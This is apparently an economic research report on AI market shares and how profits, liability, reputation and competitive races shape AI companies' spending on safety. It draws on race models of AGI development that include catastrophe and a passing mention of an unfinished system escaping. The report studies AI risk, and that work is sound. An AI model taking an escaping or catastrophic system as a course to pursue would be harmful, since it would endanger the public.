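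Open-weight models add a different kind of competition, because their developers publish the internal parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model trails closed models by six to seven months in cyber skills, and that China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish their models' parameters, earn only about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. A lag of half a year can therefore accompany a very large gap in revenue, as one would expect in a winner-take-most market. But revenue understates the effect of a free model, which may earn its developer nothing and still force competitors to lower their prices.

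### Who holds what share

No official body publishes shares of the AI market. You and Bye put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. They cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. On these figures, Anthropic has about a third of the market and OpenAI about a fifth.

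These two shares add about 1,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If hundreds of small companies split the other 47 percent, the index stays close to 1,500, below the "highly concentrated" threshold of 1,800. If one company had all of it, the index would be about 3,700. The result also depends on what the $200 billion covers, and a narrower market of only frontier models would look much more concentrated.

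Other measures cover only part of the market. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, as evidence that Google is gaining ground. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a large company that has built Claude or ChatGPT into its daily work. Venture investors also publish surveys of which models businesses buy. Some of these investors own shares in the developers they rank, and good results can raise the value of those shares.

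These figures fit a market with a few strong sellers whose ranking is still unsettled better than one that a single company has already won. They are weaker evidence of who will end up with the profits. Korinek and Vipra contrasted the fierce competition between model developers with the market for AI chips, where Nvidia had 98 percent of sales for data centres, according to one estimate from early 2024. If developers keep competing while their suppliers do not, chip and cloud companies could take much of the profit from AI.

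### AI firms with a few dozen or a few hundred staff

Anthropic's 5,300 employees are few for its revenue, but many AI firms have only a few dozen or a few hundred people. Anthropic was one of them towards the end of 2023, when it had 300 staff, OpenAI had 770 and the model developer Cohere had 275, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, or about $137,000 per employee. Since then its workforce has grown about 18-fold and its revenue per employee almost 50-fold. It became a superstar firm while hiring very quickly, not by having a small headcount.

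Few small firms can now afford to train a frontier model. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were an important reason larger companies absorbed several small ones in 2024. For example, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. You and Bye found that every other specialist model developer had annualised revenue below $1 billion.

Many small firms instead build a product on another company's model and pay for each use, or rent computing to adapt an open-weight model. Suppose a firm with 50 staff sells a coding assistant for $100 million a year and pays its model supplier $70 million. Its revenue per employee is $2 million, close to Alphabet's, but only $600,000 of that remains after the supplier's bill. This bill rises with every sale, so it is clearly a variable cost, which avoids the problem of how to count training.

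The firm also has different choices about safety. It can test its product, restrict what customers do with it and watch for misuse, but it usually cannot retrain a rented closed model. It can switch to a safer supplier if one exists, and it does not have to pay for data centres while it delays a release. A firm that adapts an open-weight model can change the model itself, but it may have to do safety work that a closed model's supplier would otherwise do.

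## Theory: how profits change one company's reasons to pay for safety

A bad enough accident could destroy the future profits that investors paid for when they bought Anthropic's shares, so the owners have a reason to pay for safety even if no law requires it. The strength of that reason depends on what the company would lose, what courts could collect from it, and who its customers are.

### What a company has to lose

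Suppose a company could take a shortcut, such as skipping a set of tests before a release. The shortcut brings a gain g. With probability p it also leads to an accident that destroys the company's franchise value V, which is the worth of the future profits it would lose if it failed or a government shut it down. The expected loss is p times V, so a company that cares only about profit refuses the shortcut when:

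pV > g

If p is 2 percent and V is $100 billion, the company refuses any shortcut that brings in less than $2 billion. If V is $1.7 trillion, a little more than Anthropic's valuation at the offering, it refuses any that brings in less than $34 billion. Both thresholds would be about 2 percent higher if the accident also wiped out the gain. Economists have tested this argument mainly on banks.

However, the gain from a shortcut may grow with the company. If a month's head start is worth 3 percent of V whatever the company's size, every company will accept a 2 percent risk of ruin to get it. A high franchise value encourages caution only if it is large compared with what the company can gain by hurrying.

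If the accident that destroyed the $1.7 trillion company also did $10 trillion of damage to outsiders, who could not recover the money, the total loss would be $11.7 trillion. The shortcut would then be worthwhile overall only if it brought in more than $234 billion, but the company would still take it for anything over $34 billion. It would accept a shortcut worth $50 billion, even though the expected cost to everyone is almost five times as much. The company would bear about 15 percent of the total loss, while a company worth $100 billion would bear only 1 percent. Once an accident is bad enough to end the company, further damage adds nothing to the owners' loss.

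The same reasoning applies to safety spending. In the table below, the chance of disaster starts at 2 percent, and each $400 million of safety work halves the remaining chance. The first $400 million removes one percentage point of risk, which is worth $1 billion to a company with a franchise value of $100 billion. The second is worth $500 million. The third is worth $250 million, which is less than it costs, so the company stops after two.

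| Losses counted | Amount at stake | Safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company's own | $100 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.5% |
| Larger company's own | $1.7 trillion | $2.4 billion | 0.03% |
| Larger company's and outsiders' | $11.7 trillion | $3.6 billion | 0.004% |

The larger company has 17 times as much to lose but spends only three times as much on safety, because each further halving of risk removes less of it. Its safety share could easily be lower than the smaller company's. It also spends $1.2 billion less than would be best for everyone. The extra spending would prevent about $2.7 billion of expected damage to outsiders but would be worth less than $500 million to the company.

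Some disasters would ruin the company's rivals too, for example if governments responded by banning the training of frontier models. If five companies were each worth $1.7 trillion, a ban would destroy $8.5 trillion of franchise value, but the company that took the shortcut would consider only its own $1.7 trillion loss. It has even less reason to be careful if it expects others to cause the disaster anyway. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of that, its shortcut puts only half as much expected value at risk, and its threshold falls from $34 billion to $17 billion.

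### What courts can collect

Courts could make the company count outsiders' losses by ordering it to pay for them, but it can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this limit affects safety. Someone with $30,000 who might have to pay $100,000 in damages will treat the liability as $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

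In Shavell's model, a person or company chooses a level of care x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. If an accident would cause a loss L, the best level of care for everyone combined minimises:

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, a company must pay for every accident it causes, but if its assets y are less than the loss L, it can pay only y. If it simply maximises its expected wealth, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)y rather than x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. It therefore takes too little care. The less it owns, the less care it takes, and if it owns very little, it takes none.

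The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless. Suppose that proper care costs $60 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent, which reduces the expected harm by $100 million. A company with $4 billion in assets can pay at most $4 billion, so under strict liability care would save it only $40 million, and it would not take proper care. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing even if an accident happens, so care saves it the whole expected payment of $80 million (2 percent of $4 billion), and it spends the $60 million. Proper care is worth its cost to a company with at least $6 billion in assets under strict liability, but only $3 billion under negligence.

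The negligence rule has two drawbacks for AI. Courts must decide what proper care is, which is difficult when companies' methods change every few months. And because a careful company pays nothing for the risk that remains, it may build systems that are too dangerous to be worth building, as Shavell notes for hazardous activities in general.

The limit on a company's liability depends on its assets, not directly on how many people it employs. One AI firm with 50 staff might have saved $5 billion from past profits, while another of the same size has $5 million in the bank and rents all its computers. A court could collect a thousand times as much from the first. Even Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit is less than 2 percent of $10 trillion, and accident victims probably could not draw on the credit. Its high share price would not help them much either, because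 an accident that destroyed the business would also destroy the value of the shares.

Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, so that the premium reflects the full expected damage. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't. In an example from his earlier paper, a utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover. If its premium doesn't depend on how well it trains its operators, it may train them less well than it would with its own $200 million at risk. An insurer of AI companies could fairly easily check whether a company had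 run a required test, but would find it much harder to tell whether researchers had properly followed up a strange result.

A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause. A chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 even though its worst accident would cost millions, so a $2 million requirement could keep out a responsible small firm. In AI, such a rule would probably also make the market more concentrated.

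### Reputation as a bond

A company that harms its customers can lose their business even if no court gets involved. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat is enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, nobody enforces contracts. Buyers cannot judge a product's quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and immediately tell all other buyers. A firm can therefore sell poor goods at the price of good ones only once.

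Even with such well-informed buyers, the threat fails if the price only just covers the cost of good quality, because an honest firm then loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers therefore expect to be cheated and will pay only for the lowest quality. Klein and Leffler conclude that the price must be high enough for honest firms to earn a continuing profit. This profit works like a bond, which is money that someone forfeits by breaking a promise.

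Suppose an honest firm earns H every year and a cheating firm earns C for one year and then nothing. With an interest rate r, honesty pays as long as:

C ÷ H < (1 + r) ÷ r

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the firm stays honest unless a year of cheating earns more than 21 times its normal profit. If it discounts future profits by 25 percent a year, perhaps because it expects a competitor to overtake it, the limit falls to 5 times its normal profit. A profitable AI company that expects a short period of success may therefore have a weaker reason to protect its reputation than a less profitable company in a stable industry.

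Part of a high markup may therefore be what customers pay for reliability. New firms may enter and compete away the profits, but in Klein and Leffler's model they do this partly by spending on things they cannot resell, such as a brand. A firm that cheated would lose this money, so the spending also discourages cheating. A start-up that has no brand and rents its computers by the month has very little of this kind of investment to lose.

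Reputation gives a company a reason to pay for safety only if people know which company was responsible for a harm. Klein and Leffler explain that when buyers can't tell who made a product, poor quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry, so the firm at fault bears only part of the loss. Much misuse of AI is hard to trace to a company. For example, the victim of a fraudulent email rarely learns which model wrote it. If investigators could identify the model in only one case out of ten, the expected loss from the shortcut for the company worth $1.7 trillion would fall from $34 billion to $3.4 billion. The victim may also never have been a customer, and so would have no business to take elsewhere.

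### The customer who is about to leave

Customers who care about safety may still not get it, because a company that charges everyone the same price has to consider who would leave if the price rose. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that a monopolist chooses quality to suit the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. The best level overall depends on what quality is worth to the average customer, which prices do not measure.

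Suppose an AI service has a million subscribers and makes a profit of $40 a month on each. A new safeguard would cost $5 a month per subscriber. It is worth $20 a month to 600,000 of them but only $2 to the other 400,000, who will cancel if the price rises by more than that. The average value is $12.80, more than twice the cost. But if the company adds the safeguard and charges $2 more, its monthly profit falls from $40 million to $37 million. If it charges $20 more, it loses 400,000 subscribers and its profit falls to $33 million. The company therefore makes the most money by leaving the safeguard out.

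If the subscribers who are about to leave were instead the most worried about safety, the company might provide more of it than the average subscriber thinks is worth the price. Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, confirms Spence's result that a monopolist can provide too much or too little quality, but finds that it generally provides too little when customers value the quality but don't use more of the product because of it. For example, people may value high water pressure because it would help put out a fire, even though they don't use more water. Customers may likewise value some AI safeguards without using the service more.

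The company could avoid the dilemma by selling two versions. If it offered the safeguard only in a premium version for $20 extra, the service in the example would earn $49 million a month, and 400,000 people would go without the safeguard. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, found that a monopolist with a range of versions usually gives customers lower quality than they would get under competition. Making the cheap version worse discourages people who can afford the expensive version from switching to the cheap one.

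In Mussa and Rosen's model, each unit of a better version costs more to make, but a software company that has developed its best version can copy it, or remove features from it, at almost no cost. In *Screening in digital monopolies*, Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) found two kinds of waste in this case. The monopolist invests too little in its best version, and it gives some customers a deliberately worse one even though the best would cost no more to supply. In the example used for the paper's diagrams, the best version has about 65 percent of the ideal quality, and 19 percent of customers get a worse one.

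When companies compete in their model, they first choose how good a product to develop and then compete on price. This drives the price of the second-best product to zero, so the company with the best product can charge only for what it offers beyond the free one. Competition leaves fewer customers with a degraded version, but it reduces investment in the best version even further. The model is about quality in general, so it applies to safety only where customers notice safety and will pay for it.

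### Safety when customers are companies

Many of an AI developer's customers are companies that compete with one another. Tsoy analyses this situation for a single AI provider. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its AI model, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety training and, finally, decide how much to sell. Tsoy assumes that only the firms pay for accidents, because the provider does not fully control how they use its AI model.

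A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

a + b ÷ n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents at the starting level of training. The number β measures how quickly training reduces this extra cost. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost.

Firms can do substantial extra training to win sales from one another. For example, if five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equals 1, the model's formulas imply that each firm's product gets about 1.9 times as much effective safety training as would maximize the industry's total profit.

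More competitors do not necessarily make products safer, because each firm then has fewer sales and saves less by lowering its accident cost per sale. If the number of firms in this example rises from two to five, each firm chooses about 20 percent less safety training. But the provider has more reason to invest when more firms pay for its model. With enough firms, its training can replace theirs entirely and raise the total amount of training.

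The provider may invest far too little because fees return only part of the benefit to it. Suppose it charges fixed subscriptions and can bargain for 40 percent of the gain from each deal. If the benefit of its data grows with the square root of the amount, it will do only about 16 percent of the training that would be best for the provider and firms together. As long as the firms also do some training, they make up the difference and their products are just as safe, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once. If they do none, the provider's low investment can make the products less safe, although strong competition between the firms may offset this.

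Making the provider liable does not necessarily increase its investment in safety. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes neither investment nor profits, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. Additional liability does lead to more safety training if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the product less profitable, which weakens the provider's reason to invest.

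These results apply only to common and fairly small failures, such as offensive answers or bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training. They do not extend to catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but it has no similar reason to pay for research that stops the underlying model from helping someone make a weapon. The economic model also assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. According to an appendix, adding more providers would lower fees without changing investment if customers could not easily switch, but that analysis includes no prize for the provider that releases a model first.

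### Leaders with a product to protect

An established company may be in less of a hurry to release a new product because it would replace one that already makes money. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the invention is a big improvement, the inventor gains all of the new profit, while the monopolist gains only the difference between the new profit and the old. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

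If a monopolist's current model earns $10 billion a year and a better one would earn $12 billion, the better model adds only $2 billion a year. A newcomer with the same model would gain the full $12 billion. Delaying release by a month for extra testing would therefore cost the newcomer $1 billion and the monopolist about $170 million. But this difference, known as the replacement effect, also gives the monopolist less reason to develop a much safer product if that product would mainly take sales from its existing one.

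Arrow was writing about monopolists protected by barriers to entry. He thought a company with a temporary lead that others could challenge was closer to the competitive case. *Product Innovation Incentives* adds that his result assumes the monopolist does not fear that a rival will innovate first, and shows that the result can reverse for new products. Suppose a rival is about to launch the better model, which would cut the leader's profit from $10 billion to $3 billion. Being first is then worth $9 billion a year to the leader instead of $2 billion.

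Frontier AI companies currently look much more like this threatened leader, because their ranking has changed recently and their models sell for only a short time. The replacement effect is therefore probably weak for them now, though it could become important if one of them gained a secure lead.

A dominant company may have a stronger reason to pay for research that its competitors can also use. Arrow expected private firms to invest too little in research, especially basic research, because others can use the results without paying for them. Suppose that a new way of detecting dangerous behaviour in models costs $400 million to develop and would save the industry $1 billion once published, split in proportion to market share. A company with 20 percent of the market would save only $200 million and so wouldn't pay for the research, but a company with half the market would pay for it because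 it would save $500 million, more than the research costs.

### When most of the value is a future prize

The franchise value argument is least reliable for companies whose value depends on winning something they don't yet have. Two companies might each be worth $450 billion. The first gets all of its value from a steady business. The second has a business worth $50 billion and a 20 percent chance of winning a market worth $2 trillion, which accounts for the other $400 billion.

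Each company can now take a shortcut with a 2 percent chance of ruin. The first company would gain $5 billion in extra sales but has an expected loss of $9 billion, so it refuses. The second company would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent, which is worth $100 billion. Its expected loss is $11 billion (2 percent of the $550 billion that the company would then be worth), so it accepts. It would accept even at an 18 percent chance of ruin.

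A high share price therefore does not by itself show that a company has good reason to be careful. Much of Anthropic's valuation, for example, depends on future growth. Some of that growth might come even if the company spent longer on testing, and that part gives its owners a reason for caution. The rest may depend on staying ahead of rival developers, in which case the cost to the owners of a month of testing depends on what those rivals do in the meantime.

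## Theory: how companies racing for a dominant position divide resources between speed and safety

When companies race, each one's best level of safety depends on the levels the others choose. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company wants to change as long as the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can still leave every company worse off than it needs to be, as when rivals match one another's safety cuts and none of them gets ahead.

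### The first formal model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) gave the first formal account of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a fixed capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

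A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives commercial reasons why enmity might be low: being first may bring only a modest advantage, or a disaster might damage the wider economy that the losing firm depends on.

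Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. With an enmity of 1, the follower would give up all safety to win. The leader can then raise its safety to only 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower would rather let a fairly safe leader win than win with a very unsafe system. This lets the leader raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

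Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to reduce the leader's margin. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

The paper's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If neither of two teams knew its own capability or its rival's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. This is because teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race.

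*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) showed that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In the paper's model, a lead only improves a team's chances of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. Learning each other's capabilities makes teams compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is very high, and it is often safer when decisiveness is moderate.

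Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, because a losing company's AI can do harm too. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters. Teams that are behind cut more corners, and every team can rely partly on the others' safety work instead of doing its own.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Capability is fixed in the 2016 model, so it cannot show what happens when companies become richer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. This model is the source of the earlier finding that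 fragmentation moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

A much simpler race shows how this can happen. Suppose an industry has $12 billion, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. Each $1 billion that the winner has spent on safety adds 20 percentage points to the chance that its AI is safe. In equilibrium, the firms divide their money as follows:

| | Two firms with $6 billion each | Six firms with $2 billion each |
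|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending on speed | $2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Each firm's spending on safety | $4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Industry's spending on speed | $4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 78% |

The share of money that goes to speed rises from 33 to 45 percent when the race grows from two firms to six. A firm that already accounts for half of the industry's speed gains less from adding to it than a firm with a smaller share, because the extra spending also raises the total that its share is measured against. Spending 1 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 percent in a race between two firms and by 0.8 percent in a race among six.

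Most of the extra danger in this example, however, comes from dividing the safety work among six firms. Even if the firms had kept their spending on speed at a third, the chance of disaster would have been 73 percent, because each would have had only $1.3 billion of safety work to rely on. The firms could reduce this danger by publishing their safety research, though each might then leave more of the work to the others.

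### Racing for something with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size. When fewer firms than this compete, reaching AGI has positive expected value for a firm, even after allowing for catastrophe. When more compete, the race is so unsafe that the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

Suppose a safe win is worth $1 trillion to a firm, a catastrophe costs it $3 trillion whoever causes it, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. Winning the race is then worth:

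0.7 × $1 trillion − 0.3 × $3 trillion = −$0.2 trillion

The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its only rival continues alone, the firm can expect to lose $0.9 trillion, with no chance of the prize. If it races and has an even chance of winning, its expected loss is $0.55 trillion. It would be no worse off racing even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

This could explain why some executives at AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda think firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, according to the policy school where they work (UChicago Harris, 2026). Such support is therefore weak evidence that a company would be careful on its own.

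*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment under uncertainty. In what it calls the "suicide region", firms invest as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. A larger shared catastrophe does not restrain them, contrary to what people often infer from nuclear deterrence. Well-designed legal liability still can, because firms have reason not to deploy an uncertified system whose risks they cannot estimate.

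### What extra resources do

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model what happens when each firm has more resources, as very profitable companies do. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of catastrophe when the market is below the critical size, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but they raise the risk when the market is above that size.

The reversal probably happens because a firm facing a negative expected value doesn't want to bring AGI closer and speeds up only to stop others from winning. It can hold back while its rivals are slow. But if they become richer and faster, AGI will probably arrive soon whatever the firm does, and it gains more from trying to be first. Each firm's extra money then gives the others another reason to hurry.

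Resources here can be money, computing power or researchers, so a company with few employees and enormous revenue counts as rich. A sudden increase in funds, such as Anthropic's from its November share offering, could make the race safer or more dangerous depending on how many serious competitors the company has. Nobody has measured the number of competitors at which the effect reverses in the real industry. That number would depend on the size of the prize and on how much a dollar of safety work reduces the risk, both highly uncertain.

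Limits on computing power would have the opposite effects to extra funds, so they could increase the risk when few firms compete. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might instead limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. In the model, a cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

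### When two rivals are worse than ten

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached a very different conclusion about the number of firms. It found that a single developer is safer than several, but that two rivals can be more reckless than any larger number.

In this model, developers make their technology more powerful by loosening its restrictions. A catastrophe occurs if any developer loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the least restricted technology determines the risk. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up power without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. All developers end up at the same level of restriction, and the one that values winning most determines which levels can last.

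That developer compares the gain from loosening with the lower chance of survival. Its gain is:

a × v × (N − 1) ÷ [N × (N + v)]

Here N is the number of developers, v is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and a measures how strongly winning depends on power. The most eager developer keeps loosening until a 1 percent step lowers the chance of survival by the percentage the formula gives. If v is 0.5 and a is 1, that is 0.10 percent for two developers, 0.095 percent for three and 0.043 percent for ten. If v is greater than 1, the formula gives a worse result for three developers than for two.

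More rivals have opposite effects in the two models because the models differ in who suffers from a reckless choice. In the simple race for $12 billion, a firm's neglect of safety matters only if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as the number of firms grows. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the others endangers itself whether it wins or not. Adding rivals lowers its chance of winning but doesn't reduce that danger.

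The right model therefore depends on the hazard. Extra firms probably make the race worse if the main risk comes from the system that eventually dominates. But if any company's unfinished system could escape or help someone start an epidemic, adding firms gives each one less to gain from taking a risk. Polborn assumes the threshold is the same for everyone, so ten equally restricted systems are no more dangerous than two, although in practice each extra company might make its own mistakes.

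### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, tries to estimate how much faster companies develop AI because they are racing. Its numbers are illustrative, since they come mostly from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Gan's assumptions.

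The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on new capabilities, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. At this pace, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Slower development gives safety research more time to produce results before the most dangerous systems exist.

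Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. A company in the race requires a reduction of:

N × r + k × (N − 1) × w

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which lowers the value of profits received later. k measures how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning, and w is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, k at 7.5 percent and w at one half, the requirement is about 8.3 percent, so a month of delay would have to raise a company's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 percent to about 27 percent, for example.

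If the companies followed a common rule, they would all arrive at the same time and none could gain on the others. They would also count the full danger, instead of each counting a third of it. They would then accept a month of delay to reduce the danger by just 0.25 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points of reduction that a racing company requires.

| Situation in the model | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
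|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, with a 25% safety share | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Three, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Raising the share of resources that every company spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 21 percentage points while they race, partly because greater safety makes it worthwhile to go faster. If the companies spend the same share on safety and also follow a common rule on speed, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Gan therefore expects safety audits without a speed limit to leave companies racing as fast as before.

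A higher safety share may have a smaller effect in the model than in reality. With a 25 percent safety share, the modeled racing companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers, because current revenue does not enter their calculations. A real company that needs income from customers to pay for its computers could not respond so strongly.

One company achieves little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the research share of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is only about a quarter of the drop under a rule that binds everyone. In the other race model, however, UChicago Harris reports that competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, and all of them can benefit. In Gan's model, a little restraint can make rivals speed up if the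 prize is small compared with the rest of their value.

Companies could stop racing without a rule on speed if they all published their capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, they would publish late and withhold some results, which would restore part of the advantage of being fast. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published work.

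### Where the calibration fails

The model is not evidence that the contest is the main cause of speed in the real industry. Gan assumed that racing companies use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The other reasons for speed were too weak to explain it, so the contest had to account for the rest.

The contest's share of the danger also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after each company has been made to count all the danger it creates closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the larger problem becomes that each company ignores the harm to the others.

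If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, companies would use more than half of their computing power for research even without a prize for being first, so no strength of contest can produce the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

The calibration also fails if takeoff takes less than about 13 months. Delay gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems that already exist, and in a short takeoff that exposure cancels much more of the benefit. When Gan kept the contest at its original strength, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months raced at the highest possible speed. Racing is still faster than a common rule in these cases, but the comparison of 18 months with 69 no longer holds.

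More basically, the model assumes that safety knowledge grows with time. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, neither racing companies nor those under a common rule would slow down in the model.

### When companies can see each other stop

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied why such a pause is hard to achieve. In their model, two companies keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends on whichever company's technology is more advanced, and it disappears once both companies have stopped.

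A company keeps going as long as the percentage that progress adds to its profits is greater than the percentage chance of losing them all. For example, it would continue if another month added 3 percent to future profits and carried a 2 percent chance of disaster.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends somewhere between two points. The earliest is where a monopolist would stop. The latest is where a company would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival would stay at its present level. A company that stops at the latest point knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue, so neither goes further.

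In one of the paper's examples with moderately strong rivalry, the floor is 1.9 on a scale of technological progress and the ceiling is about 3.5. Both companies continue to the ceiling, where the rate of disaster is almost twice as high as at the floor. Competition makes the outcome considerably worse here, but the race still ends because the danger eventually makes stopping worthwhile, provided that each company can rely on the other to respond.

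If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop may lose business for a long time while the danger continues. Both may then race until a disaster happens. In the paper's main example, this can occur if a company takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to discover that its rival has stopped. If each unit is a year, a real halt would almost certainly be discovered sooner. When detection is quick, the companies do stop, but they pass the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

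Mistrust is a greater obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be irrational and never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may either stop together or race forever. With high trust, an endless race between two rational companies becomes unlikely.

Faster monitoring can make companies less willing to stop before it makes them more willing. Suppose time is again measured in years and each company thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years, rational companies can still stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a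 rational rival will soon follow.

These times come from an example with a very high risk of disaster, so they are weak evidence of how fast monitoring of AI companies needs to be. The underlying problem could still affect a real agreement. Better monitoring helps a company that is willing to stop first, but it also helps one that wants to keep developing until it is sure of the other company.

### Releasing early or waiting for a rival's mistake

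A company can also be careful by delaying the release of a finished product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If a company releases early and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. If the system is unsafe, it causes harm once, and the company then withdraws it.

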